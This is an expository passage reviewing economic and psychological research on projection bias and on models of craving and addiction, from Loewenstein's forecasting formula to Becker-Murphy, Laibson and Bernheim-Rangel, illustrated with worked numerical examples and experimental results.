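In this formula, α measures the strength of the bias from 0 to 1, not the level of a visceral factor as before. At α = 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and at α = 1 she expects them to match her present ones. Suppose a meal is worth 20 to her when she is hungry and 5 when she has eaten, and α is 0.4. After lunch, she predicts dinner will be worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 when she is hungry. If she is hungry now, she predicts a meal after lunch tomorrow will be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. Both times she gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size.

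The person then chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of these predicted utilities. She behaves like a rational person with mistaken forecasts and does not notice the mistake.

In the model, she predicts correctly that she will be hungry and misjudges only what hunger will do to her tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues note that it would make little difference if she had things the other way round. To see why, suppose the value of the meal rises in a straight line from 5 at hunger 0 to 20 at hunger 10. The meal is worth 14 at hunger 6. Someone who knows exactly what every level of hunger does to her, but expects to be at 6 instead of 10, will therefore make the same forecast and the same choice. In general, when utility is linear in the state,

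(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′) = u(c, (1 − α)s + αs′)

If utility varies continuously but nonlinearly with a person's state, some intermediate state still gives the utility they predict for any one good, though that state may differ between goods. It is therefore hard to tell the two errors apart from people's choices, but a researcher could do so by asking people how hungry they expect to be.

People can mispredict their future utility and still keep to their plans. Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a student who starts smoking and intends to quit at graduation. She will still quit on schedule if she underestimates the damage to her health but correctly predicts her craving, whereas she may keep smoking if she underestimates the craving. Keeping to a plan depends on correctly predicting how one will later rank the options, and hunger and craving change that ranking.

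The simple formula has limits that its creators acknowledge. It uses one α for every kind of state, so it implies that a person is as bad at predicting thirst as at predicting cocaine addiction. It also implies that hungry people are exactly as bad at imagining fullness as full people are at imagining hunger. And it assumes that people know which way their tastes will change. Noise may be an exception, since people seem to expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.

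### Next week's snack

Read and van Leeuwen's study of 200 employees at firms in Amsterdam fits the formula best. They visited the employees at work and asked each one to choose a free snack to receive the following week. The healthy choices were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars. They approached half the employees just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also told each person at which of these two times the snack would arrive, which produced four groups of 50.

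When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again from the full range. The last column of the table is based on their counts of the people who changed their minds.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack will arrive | Unhealthy, chosen in advance | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
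| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

When people chose snacks in advance, they partly took their future hunger into account. Among those who were hungry when they chose, the share choosing an unhealthy snack fell from 78 to 42 percent if the snack would arrive after lunch. But only 26 percent of people who were already full chose an unhealthy snack for that time, so the hungry choosers had not adjusted enough.

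The formula gives a rough idea of how far short they fell. Suppose that the 78 and 26 percent shares, from people choosing for the state they were already in, represent true tastes for the two states. For hungry choosers expecting to be sated,

42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, so α = 16/52 ≈ 0.31

For sated choosers expecting to be hungry,

56 = (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so α = 22/52 ≈ 0.42

These figures only illustrate the formula, which is about utilities, whereas the percentages are shares of people making a choice. A small change in everyone's utility could change many choices or none, depending on how many people were close to indifferent. The gaps of 16 and 22 points also each have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the difference between them is no reason to think that imagining hunger is harder than imagining fullness. The percentages themselves are slightly uncertain, because the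 paper's counts of people imply 44 and 54 percent for the two mixed groups instead of 42 and 56. The evidence for an overall effect of present hunger is stronger, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 studies.

The last column is harder to explain, because people who choose after lunch for after lunch are already in the state they will be in when they eat. In the formula, α then makes no difference, so they should predict correctly. Yet only 26 percent of them chose an unhealthy snack in advance, and 70 percent did on the day. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to a separate tendency to overweight immediate pleasure. They argue that these people could tell from their present appetite what they would want, and chose fruit to make their future selves behave better.

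The estimates of α therefore depend on treating advance choices as the standard of true taste. If the choices on the day are the standard, most of the advance choices are much healthier than the tastes of both hungry and sated people, rather than between them. The experimenters also did not ask anyone for a forecast. A hungry person might choose a Snickers for next week because hunger has weakened her resolve to eat better, even if she knows exactly how she will feel when it arrives.

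### Coffee mugs

Experiments on ownership have the advantage of measuring predictions directly. People usually demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In one experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people given a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, and people without one offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and was paid for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two real prices. The formula gives an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers, although they were predicting other people's valuations instead of their own.

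Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug, told them to imagine having won it, and asked at what price they would exchange it for cash. Later the students received the mug and named a real price. The 14 students at Carnegie Mellon University predicted $3.73 but asked for $5.40, and the 22 at the University of Pittsburgh predicted $3.27 but asked for $4.56. Other students, who received the mug without making a prediction, asked for even more: $6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh. This suggests that making a prediction held down the later price. If so, the comparison within each group understates the error. In another of their studies, people with a 50 percent chance of getting an object valued it no more than people who would have had to buy it, so they seem not to have anticipated the effect of ownership at all.

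Projection bias may also make the endowment effect larger. In a model from the working paper by Loewenstein and colleagues, a new owner briefly feels a gain and a seller briefly feels a stronger loss, but both get used to the change. Projection bias makes each expect the feeling to last. Suppose the lasting value of a mug is $2, the brief gain is worth $1 and the brief loss $3. Unbiased buyers would pay $3 and unbiased sellers would ask $5. With a bias of α = 0.4, the prices become $3.40 and $6.20.

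Owning a mug is not a drive state, so the mug experiments show that people make the same error even when hunger cannot have weakened their self-control.

### Thirst, craving and sexual arousal

Evidence on thirst is mixed. In one experiment, people imagined hikers stranded without food or water. Those who had just exercised mentioned the hikers' thirst more often than those who had not yet exercised, but they did not mention the hikers' hunger more often. This suggests that they were projecting their own thirst and not just general discomfort.

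Another test is to ask people what they will want tomorrow. Kramer and colleagues gave 33 adults salty pretzels, and only 21 percent of them chose pretzels over water for the next day. Among 32 other adults who had eaten no pretzels, 66 percent chose pretzels. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they questioned one group in a laboratory and the other after a lecture.

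The difference disappeared in *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* (Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), which randomly assigned 198 students in a single laboratory to eat pretzels or not. Twenty percent of the students who had eaten pretzels chose pretzels, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. With about 100 students in each group, this result is hard to reconcile with a gap near the original 45 points, but a smaller effect is still possible, partly because so few students wanted pretzels to begin with. When Mazachowsky and colleagues questioned another 63 students at a lecture, 32 percent chose pretzels, so the setting doesn't explain the earlier 66 percent.

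Across both laboratory groups, thirstier students were more likely to choose water for the next day. Mazachowsky and colleagues take this as partial support for the original finding. However, a student who is often thirsty, or who likes water, would be thirstier than average today and would be right to choose water for tomorrow. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it shows no effect.

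Studies of drug craving have used real choices with higher stakes. For eight weeks, Badger, Loewenstein and others followed 13 heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. In the central comparison, described in Jarrett's (2007) *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, participants chose between various sums of money and an extra dose, either of which would arrive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median value they placed on the extra dose was $35 just after a regular dose and $60 just before one, when they were craving buprenorphine.

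Since the money and the drug would arrive on the same day, greater impatience during craving cannot easily explain the difference. The formula also gives a lower limit for the bias, α. If a dose is truly worth $60 to someone who is craving and $x to someone who has just had one and will not be craving later, then 35 = (1 − α) × 60 + αx. As long as x is not negative, α is at least 25/60, or about 0.42. Craving participants valued the extra dose at $75 when it was available immediately, so immediacy made it more attractive, as in the snack study. With only 13 participants, all these amounts are rough.

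The best-known study of sexual arousal, *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006), put male college students in either an aroused state, through self-stimulation, or a neutral one, and asked them for judgments and hypothetical decisions. According to Imhoff and Schmidt's summary, arousal broadened the range of the men's sexual interests and made them more willing to behave coercively. A calm student's answers can be read as a forecast, because the situations he is imagining would presumably involve arousal. But the study did not observe how either group would act in those situations, so it cannot show whose answers were more accurate.

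Later work also finds that arousal affects stated intentions, but the effect may be smaller than first reported. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that compared arousal with anger, amusement and a neutral condition, found a weaker effect on sexual decisions than the original study. Crosby et al. (2021) cite two studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. They also cite work on blackjack in which men took more risks after seeing attractive faces, and a later experiment in which arousal made both men and women play more riskily. These studies support the claim that arousal changes choices. An empathy gap also requires that people fail to expect the change, and most of these studies do not measure expectations.

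Loewenstein's evidence about fear comes mainly from attempts to frighten people into behaving better. In a 1953 experiment, people who heard more frightening lectures on dental hygiene were more vigilant immediately afterward than those who heard milder ones, but less vigilant a week later. Programs that took at-risk young people on tours of a maximum security prison seem to have had the opposite of the intended effect. Loewenstein suggests that when the young people later thought about prison, they no longer felt afraid and concluded that it couldn't be so bad. The usual explanation is that frightening messages make people defensive, and neither case rules it out.

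### Purchases and work

Economists have looked for the same error in ordinary purchases, with current weather in place of current hunger. The weather on the day of purchase should hardly matter to someone buying a tent or a coat that will last many years, but a buyer with projection bias overvalues the coat on cold days. If its average value to her is $2 a day over 100 days, but it feels worth $5 on a freezing day, and she gives that day's value a weight of α = 0.4, she expects a total of 100 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) = $320 from a coat worth $200 to her.

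Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) tested for projection bias in catalog orders for cold-weather items. They found that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, customers were about 4 percent more likely to return what they had bought. This rules out the simple alternative that people ordered on cold days because they needed warm clothes, since they should then have been less likely to send them back. Busse and colleagues (2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that buyers chose convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles partly according to the weather at the time. Their data fit projection bias, but also the idea that sunshine draws attention to the advantages of an open roof.

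Fatigue can distort a plan for work in the same way. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) paid people to do tedious tasks and found that those who had just finished a batch agreed to do fewer at a later date. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) models how this bias affects a person whose own work changes her state. Suppose that each hour of work pays $5, and that the effort of continuing after s hours costs a worker s dollars an hour. She ought to stop after five hours. If she plans the day when fresh, with α = 0.4, she expects the cost to be only 0.6s, so she plans to work a little over eight hours. As she tires, her estimate rises to the true cost, and she stops at five hours, having mispredicted only her own tiredness. A person who overweights the present can also abandon a plan in this way, so a broken plan alone does not identify the cause.

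### Rival explanations

Much of the wider evidence for projection bias comes from comparing healthy people's forecasts with patients' reports. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not patients predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on long-term dialysis, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. Healthy people may fail to foresee how well they would adapt, which would explain the gap. Patients may also use the scale differently. For example, a patient might report 0.8 because they are comparing themselves with other patients.

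Patients and healthy people may use rating scales differently. Loewenstein and colleagues call this a pervasive problem for studies that compare the two groups, but they don't think it explains the whole gap between healthy people's predictions and patients' reports. When researchers made the scales more precise, the gap grew. Getting healthy people to think carefully about adaptation moved their predictions toward the patients' reports, which should not happen if the two groups merely used the numbers differently. In another study, people who personally knew a lottery winner or someone with paraplegia expected much more adaptation than others did. The objection hardly applies to the snack, mug and buprenorphine experiments, which used choices or prices.

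Another explanation is a focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Someone asked about dialysis thinks about the machine and forgets that patients also watch films and see friends. If this were the cause, encouraging people to think about the rest of patients' lives should raise their estimates of patients' quality of life. Loewenstein and colleagues report that various attempts to encourage this lowered the estimates. The focusing illusion also doesn't easily explain why people answer the same question about next week's snack differently before and after lunch.

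Selective attention could explain that difference. If hunger draws attention to chocolate bars, a hungry person might choose one for next week without making any forecast. But the evidence that hunger has this effect is shaky. *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues* reports two failed attempts to replicate an earlier finding that food captures hungry people's attention more easily. These failures weaken the attention account but don't rule it out, because the test may be too insensitive to detect subtle changes in motivation, and laboratory hunger may be too mild to cause larger ones.

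Experience can help people correct these mistakes. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* cites an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which people predicted their own behavior less overoptimistically after seeing how their earlier predictions turned out. But people learn the right lesson only if they identify what went wrong, so they can keep making mistakes even about hunger, which they feel every day. A diner who loved a restaurant because she arrived starving may credit the cooking and expect to love it just as much the next time, when she is not hungry.

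## Cravings as changed tastes or as loss of control over choice

A craving may make a cigarette worth more to a smoker, so that smoking becomes her best option, or it may stop her from weighing her options at all. Both effects are distinct from the mistake of expecting beforehand that the cigarette will be easy to refuse. Economists have built models of both effects, mostly to explain addiction, and the models' predictions differ on how much a tax, a cash offer or a timely word from a friend can change what she does.

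### Past use as a stock

Becker and Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even severe addicts usually have stable preferences and plan ahead. In their model, a consumer's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is her use of the addictive good, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock built up by her past use. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate c − gS, so it grows with use and fades at a constant rate g. If she smokes ten cigarettes a day and a fifth of the stock fades daily, the stock settles at 50.

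With a harmful good, a larger stock lowers the utility she gets from any given amount, which is a form of tolerance. It also raises the extra utility of one more cigarette. She knows this, so she counts the full price of a cigarette as its shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do to her later health and earnings. She then chooses the affordable lifetime plan with the highest discounted utility.

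Becker and Murphy count a good as addictive for a person if using more of it now leads her to use more later. It isn't enough that past use makes the next cigarette more attractive, because a larger stock can also make each further cigarette more harmful. Past use wins out when

(ρ + 2g)F_cS > −F_SS

Here F is her utility after allowing for lost earnings and what she spends on other goods. F_cS measures how much the stock adds to the value of using now, −F_SS measures how fast the damage accelerates as the stock grows, and ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Impatient people are more prone to addiction. So are users of goods whose effects fade quickly, because the harm from today's use doesn't last.

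If the left side is large enough, there is a critical stock below which a person's use gradually falls to zero and above which it rises. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why a period of stress, such as a divorce or a tour of duty in Vietnam, can leave someone addicted after the stress has ended. It also lets them answer the objection that real addicts are miserable. People may start drinking heavily because they are unhappy, and on this account they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them.

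This is state-dependent utility with a person's history as the state. But a stock of past consumption that changes over weeks can't explain why someone who hasn't thought about cigarettes all afternoon badly wants one when they walk into a bar.

### Cues that raise the value of using

Laibson (2001), in *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, kept the assumption that people plan rationally but made their habits depend on cues in their surroundings. When a cue and a good occur together often enough, the cue comes to raise the good's marginal utility. As Pennesi (2020) describes the model in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a cue appears at random in each period and activates a "compensatory process", a learned adjustment specific to that cue. The person then takes one of two actions, and her action changes the strength of the process the next time the cue appears.

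For a drinker, the utility of drinking (a = 1) or abstaining (a = 0) can be written as

u(a − λx) + (1 − a)w

where x is the strength of the habit attached to the cue that is present, λ is how much the habit matters, and w is the value of whatever she would do instead of drinking. The function u is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. Because of this, a stronger habit makes her worse off if she abstains and only a little worse off if she drinks. With λ = 1, w = 8 and u(z) = 10z − 5z², the utilities are:

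| | Drink | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cue (x = 0) | 5 | 8 |
| Cue present (x = 0.5) | 3.75 | 1.75 |

She abstains when the cue is absent and drinks when it is present, although her utility function is the same in both cases. The cue also leaves her worse off whatever she does, since it lowers the highest utility she can reach from 8 to 3.75. If the short way home passes the bar, she has reason to take a longer one, provided the detour lowers her utility by less than 4.25. This is the costly cue management in Laibson's theory, and it requires no more conflict within the person than avoiding a meadow does for someone with hay fever.

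Laibson also derives what he calls cue-based spikes in impatience. Suppose the drinker must decide now whether to have a free drink today or tomorrow, and leave w aside. A drink adds 10 to her utility when the cue is present and 5 when it is absent. If the chance of meeting the cue tomorrow is one in five, tomorrow's drink is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 to her. She waits if the cue is absent today, because 6 is more than 5, but drinks now if it is present, because 10 is more than 6. She discounts the future the same way in both cases, although the cue would make it look to an observer as if she had suddenly stopped caring about it.

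This differs from Loewenstein's third proposition, in which hunger makes people take a small meal today even if they will be just as hungry tomorrow. In the cue model, the spike comes from the difference between today and tomorrow. If the drinker knew the same cue would be present on both days, a drink would be worth 10 to her on either day, and a small bonus would persuade her to wait. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two theories by guaranteeing the cue on the second day.

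Pennesi points out that the compensatory process requires past pairings, so the model does not apply the first time a person encounters a cue.

### The override model

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, thought that models of this kind miss addicts' frequent reports that they know using the drug is a mistake even as they use it. They quoted the story, also used by Loewenstein, of the addict who rushed out for heroin. If a person always maximizes a utility function that describes her well-being at that moment, she can regret a choice later, but she can't be making a mistake by her own standards when she makes it.

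They attribute the mistake to attention. Before the brain can evaluate options, it has to identify them and foresee their consequences. It can't consider everything, so it learns shortcuts. The smell of a barbecue makes a person hungry and turns her thoughts to getting food, which is usually useful. In their account, addictive drugs teach the brain a bad shortcut. A cue then makes the user think so much about the drug and the high that she never properly considers abstaining.

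The formal model reduces this to two modes. In the cold mode a user considers every option and forecasts perfectly, including the risk of losing control. In the hot mode she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. Each period begins in the cold mode, and she chooses among exposure (E), such as a party where people are using; avoidance (A), such as an evening at home; and a residential clinic (R), where she can't get the drug. A cue then triggers the hot mode with probability p_s^E after exposure or a lower probability p_s^A after avoidance. Neither probability falls as her level of addiction s rises. Using the drug moves her up a level and abstaining moves her down one. The level cannot exceed a maximum S, and someone who has ever used can't return to level 0, where cues can't trigger the hot mode.

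The version that they published as *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) puts the whole problem into one equation. For a user at level s,

V_s = max { u_s^a + πb_s^a + δ[(1 − π)V_{s−1} + πV_{s+1}] }

V_s is the value of being at level s, u_s^a is the payoff from activity a without the drug, b_s^a is the immediate net benefit of using, and δ is the discount factor. At the ends of the scale, V_1 replaces V_{s−1} when s is 1, and V_S replaces V_{s+1} when s is S. The probability of use, π, is 1 if the user plans to use, p_s^E if she goes to the party planning to abstain, p_s^A if she stays at home planning to abstain, and 0 if she is in the clinic. In the cold mode, she chooses the plan with the highest total.

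Her choice depends mainly on how much using the drug today reduces the value of her future, which is δ(V_{s−1} − V_{s+1}). Suppose an evening is worth 10 at the party, 8 at home and 5 in the clinic, the drug adds 4, and the probability of a hot mode is 0.6 at the party and 0.2 at home. The table gives the value of each plan, counting the future after abstaining as zero.

| Future cost of using today | Party, use | Party, try to abstain | Home, try to abstain | Clinic |
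| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | **11** | 10.6 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | **8.8** | 7.6 | 5 |
| 12 | 2 | 5.2 | **6.4** | 5 |
| 20 | −6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | **5** |

Someone for whom the drug does little lasting harm uses it on purpose. As the harm grows, she tries to abstain, first while still going to parties, then by staying at home, and finally by paying for a clinic. Along the way, she sometimes uses the drug when she had meant not to. This seems to describe many smokers. Bernheim and Rangel report that 70 percent of American smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 percent abstained for more than three months.

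In Becker and Murphy's model, a consumer uses more today if she expects some event to raise her use later, because present and future use are complements. Bernheim and Rangel get the same result when the drug will be more enjoyable at later stages of addiction. But if later stages instead make the hot mode more likely, a user at an early stage uses less, or at least no more, because the prospect of losing control gives her a reason to hold back. By the same logic, cheaper treatment for advanced addicts may encourage beginners.

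Bernheim and Rangel also object that the other theories conflict with tolerance. Those theories assume that past use raises the marginal utility of the drug, yet users carry on compulsively as the high weakens. This objection is weaker than it looks, because users can enjoy a drug less and still have a stronger reason to take it if going without has become worse. In the drinker's table, the cue lowers the utility of drinking from 5 to 3.75, so she enjoys the drink less. But it lowers the utility of abstaining much further, so the gain from drinking, before subtracting what she gives up for it, doubles from 5 to 10.

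Bernheim and Rangel's override model does not explicitly consider recovery without treatment, which is common. To address this, *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* adds a process of appraisal, based on past experience and expected consequences, that reduces the payoff from use as the user ages and strengthens her control over the impulse.

### False utility and missing choice

In Laibson's model, a cue changes what a person wants. Bernheim and Rangel instead assume that her preferences stay the same and that the cue puts her in a hot mode, which changes how she thinks. They add that one cue could do both. The hot mode would then also enter the utility function, which would complicate the mathematics but create no basic difficulty.

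Their contrast with Loewenstein is narrower. They read his hot agent as maximizing a "false" utility function, which fits his distinction between actual and desired value. Suppose a craving addict acts as if a dose were worth $200, when by her own standards it is worth less than nothing. She is still comparing options, so she would accept $250 to leave the dose alone. In the override model she would accept no offer, because what she could gain by abstaining doesn't affect what she does. Loewenstein comes closer to the override model in his remarks about behavior that isn't volitional, but not in his equations.

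An override is also the closest equivalent in economics to the drive model's triggered action, because the cue produces the action without any comparison of options. Bernheim and Rangel add a planner who knows that cues can trigger the action and can affect how often they do.

They support the assumption with research on the brain's dopamine system, which nearly all addictive drugs stimulate. Dopamine surges when a reward is coming and not while an animal consumes it, and rats still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes after experimenters impaired their dopamine transmission. These findings are evidence against scientists' earlier view that dopamine activity is pleasure itself. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge concluded that drugs sensitize the system for "wanting" without changing "liking". Berridge and Aldridge put this in terms of utility. A cue can raise decision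 utility, the weight an option carries in choice, without a matching change in experienced utility, the pleasure it gives.

This evidence supports a gap between wanting and liking, but it doesn't favor the override over the false utility function. Raising an option's decision utility gives it more weight in the choice, but another option can still outweigh it. Bernheim and Rangel also cite automatic drug use, which is fast, hard to interrupt and sometimes outside awareness. That is closer to the override they assume.

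### Weighing a hot self against a cold one

Between a planner whose tastes shift and an agent who at times can't choose lie models in which two evaluations compete. Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue proposed one in 2004 and developed it with Sudeep Bhatia in 2015. A deliberative process evaluates options by broad goals, an affective process evaluates them by present feeling, and the person's willpower limits how far deliberation can prevail. In a simple form, she chooses x to maximize

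U(x) + hM(x)

where U is the deliberative evaluation, M is the affective one, and h is larger when her willpower is weaker. Say deliberation gives 10 to abstaining and 4 to using, and affect gives 0 and 8. When h is 0.5, using scores 8 and she abstains. When she is tired and h is 1, using scores 12 and she gives in. A penalty that takes 3 off the deliberative value of using would bring that score down to 9, and she would abstain again. Feelings can win in this model, but they never put the decision out of reach of incentives.

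Pennesi makes the balance depend on the cue instead of on willpower. If θ is the intensity of the cue, from 0 for no cue to 1 for the strongest that a person could tell apart, her utility is

u_θ = (1 − φ(θ))u + φ(θ)v

The cold self has the utility function u, and the hot self has v. The function φ converts the cue's intensity, θ, into the hot self's share of the decision, which rises from 0 to 1. In Pennesi's example, a shopper chooses between a familiar caffeinated drink, worth 0.5 to both selves, and a new energy drink, worth 0 to the cold self and 1 to the hot self. If φ(θ) = θ, a small advertisement with intensity 0.3 gives the energy drink a value of 0.3, so she buys the familiar drink. She switches to the energy drink once the intensity passes 0.5.

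Choices alone can't reveal this structure. Someone who saw the shopper buy each drink on different days would conclude that she was indifferent or inconsistent. Pennesi therefore combines her choices with a measurement that is not a choice, such as the size of the advertisement or the loudness of the music. At any fixed intensity, her choices must satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility. As the intensity rises, her preference between any two options may reverse at most once. The two selves must also disagree enough for her choices to reveal φ. An experimenter could refute the model with two options and three intensities. If a shopper chose the energy drink with no cue, the familiar drink with a weak cue and the energy drink again with a strong one, her preference would have reversed twice, which the model rules out.

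These conditions also limit what one can infer from comparing people. Richard Pollay and colleagues estimated in 1996 that teenagers are three times as responsive to cigarette advertising as adults. But teenagers might have a hot self that likes cigarettes more, without giving it any more weight than adults do. Pennesi shows that a difference in buying measures a difference in responsiveness only between people whose hot selves have the same preferences and whose cold selves do too.

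Pennesi's model can also explain impatience if the hot self cares only about the present. The combined utility then has the form of the uneven discounting that Loewenstein criticized, with an extra penalty γ = 1 − φ(θ) on everything later. With no cue, γ is 1 and there is no penalty. A cue that gives the hot self a weight of 0.4 lowers γ to 0.6, and the person takes 10 now over 12 tomorrow, as in the earlier case of Monday's and Tuesday's rewards. Because the penalty applies to every good, a sexual image can make someone impatient about money. Pennesi cites experiments that found this effect. These results are hard to explain with Laibson's model, in which a cue raises the value only of the good it has accompanied.

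If φ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, the hot self takes full control at that point. Pennesi describes this special case as qualitatively similar to Bernheim and Rangel's model, but the hot self still ranks options by v, so it might prefer a large enough sum of money to the drug. The two models coincide only if v ranks drug use first in every situation.

### Prices, payments and reminders

The models differ most over what happens when someone intervenes after a craving has begun.

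| Model | Price known in advance | Payment for abstaining, offered during a craving | Reminder of harms already known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock of past use | Lowers use, increasingly over time | Works like a price | No effect |
| Cue raises marginal utility | Lowers use | Works if large enough | No effect, unless the reminder is itself a cue |
| Override | Lowers planned use and encourages avoidance | No effect | Works only by preventing or ending the hot mode |
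| Weighted selves | Lowers use | Works if large enough, usually less well under a strong cue | Works if it gives the cold self more weight |

There is good evidence that users respond to prices. Most of the estimates that Becker and Murphy cite imply that a 10 percent rise in the price of cigarettes reduces demand by 4 to 5 percent, and their own work with Michael Grossman puts the long-run figure at about 6 percent. They also cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent after 11 years. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* used interviews with adults from a national health survey and found that smokers do not behave myopically. Bernheim and Rangel accept this evidence and cite work by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi in which smokers cut down before a price increase.

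Most of these figures combine heavy smokers with light smokers and people who never started. Philip Cook and George Tauchen came closer to measuring addicts' response. They found that even small changes in state liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from liver cirrhosis, which heavy drinking often causes. Becker and Murphy observe that either heavy drinkers cut back when liquor costs more, or fewer people become heavy drinkers.

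These findings rule out a pure override, in which cues cause all drug use and people's plans don't affect whether cues arrive. They don't rule out Bernheim and Rangel's version, in which people respond to prices when they plan but not in the hot mode. In the earlier example, the user whose future cost is 3 goes to the party and uses. If that cost stays fixed and a tax cuts the drug's net benefit from 4 to 2, her best plan is to try to abstain at the party, which is worth 9.4, compared with 9 for choosing to use. Her probability of using falls from 1 to 0.6. If the tax is so heavy that the net benefit is −5, she stays at home, and the probability falls to 0.2. The heavier tax therefore reduces her demand by four-fifths, although the price has no effect on what she does in the hot mode.

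A sharper test would change the price without warning after the craving has begun. The buprenorphine experiment came close, since craving participants put a finite price, a median of $75, on an immediate dose. A typical participant would therefore have given up the dose for a larger sum, which an agent in the hot mode would never do. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that an orderly choice in a clinic is very different from meeting a dealer on the street, and that offering cash draws attention to the alternative, which the hot mode is supposed to prevent. This reply would preserve the model, but it implies that the hot mode covers only some cravings and that an offer of money might end it.

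Animal experiments suggest that cravings can override choice, but they don't settle the matter. Rats that could stimulate their own dopamine system by pressing a lever did so thousands of times an hour, ignored food and water, and endured painful shocks to reach the lever. These results can't distinguish an override from a very large but finite marginal utility of stimulation, because they show only that this much hunger, thirst and pain did not deter the rats.

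Bernheim and Rangel claim that an addict who is craving a drug is less likely to use it if someone reminds her of consequences she already knows. They also note that people who have been sober for years still go to Alcoholics Anonymous, where they learn nothing new. If behavior directly reflects preferences and information, neither the reminders nor the meetings should make a difference. But the evidence about reminders comes from descriptions of addicts' experiences, and they concede that nobody has objective tests of how well groups like Alcoholics Anonymous work. Members may also go for company, or because a meeting keeps them away from a bar.

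Mischel's experiments provide better evidence about attention. Children waited longer when the prizes were out of sight. Giving them a toy also helped, even one that other children found uninteresting. Advising them not to think about the prize backfired, because they kept checking whether they were thinking about it. Children under four didn't mind whether the prize was visible, while those over five preferred it hidden and could partly explain why.

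Laibson's model can explain part of this. A visible prize is a cue that raises the value of eating, and an older child who asks for the prize to be covered is managing that cue. The toy is harder to explain, since it doesn't hide the prize or seem to be worth much. The override model also fits imperfectly, because the children often resisted for a while before giving in, whereas a child in the hot mode would have rung the bell at once. A model with continuous weights fits better. In that model, a distraction lowers the weight on the hot self.

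Some evidence fits almost any of the models. After coming home, American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often than other young male addicts. Becker and Murphy treat the war as a temporary source of stress, with most soldiers recovering once it ended. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans met fewer of the cues they had learned to associate with the drugs abroad. Laibson's model would also point to the missing cues, but without assuming any loss of control. Coming home removed the stress and the cues together, so the veterans' recovery can't show which mattered.

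### Whether a hot choice can be shown to be a mistake

A person who gives in to a craving may be doing what is best for her at that moment if the craving has changed her tastes, but she may not be if it has overridden her choice. The same behavior therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether to help her stop. Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that we can never tell from behavior alone which conclusion is right.

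Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death. Her choices don't prove that she is better off having the option of cake, because her well-being could depend on the options she had as well as on the one she took. Suppose she would be happiest if death were unavoidable, less happy eating cake when she could have died, and least happy dying when she could have had cake. She would then choose cake every time and still be worse off for having the option, and no one could tell this from her choices. Everyone rightly rejects the idea that the option harms her, but they do so on the basis of common sense, which is an assumption from outside the data.

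One can defend any rational account of addiction with the same reasoning. Suppose a cue makes the drug enormously valuable to Bernheim and Rangel's user while the hot mode lasts. She would take the drug on exactly the same occasions as in their model, but each dose would now be good for her. Kőszegi and Rabin call such constructions replicator models. They reject those that fit the behavior only by assuming tastes that nobody would have predicted beforehand, but they don't reject all replicator models, since economists are sometimes right to find a sensible motive where others see an error.

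Choices can reveal a mistake, but only with a modest assumption about preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a gambler choosing between two bets on a coin flip. The first pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the second pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. When she has seen no earlier flips, she takes the first bet, which has the higher average payoff. After three heads in a row, she takes the second. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must falsely believe that tails is now more likely than heads.

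A similar test for craving would need a choice in which craving can't plausibly change the right answer. If someone bought a dose for $60 when an identical one beside it was $40, a failure of attention would explain the purchase, but a taste for the drug, however strong, would not. Buying a $60 dose with no cheaper one available wouldn't show such a failure, because a craving could make the dose worth $60 to the buyer.

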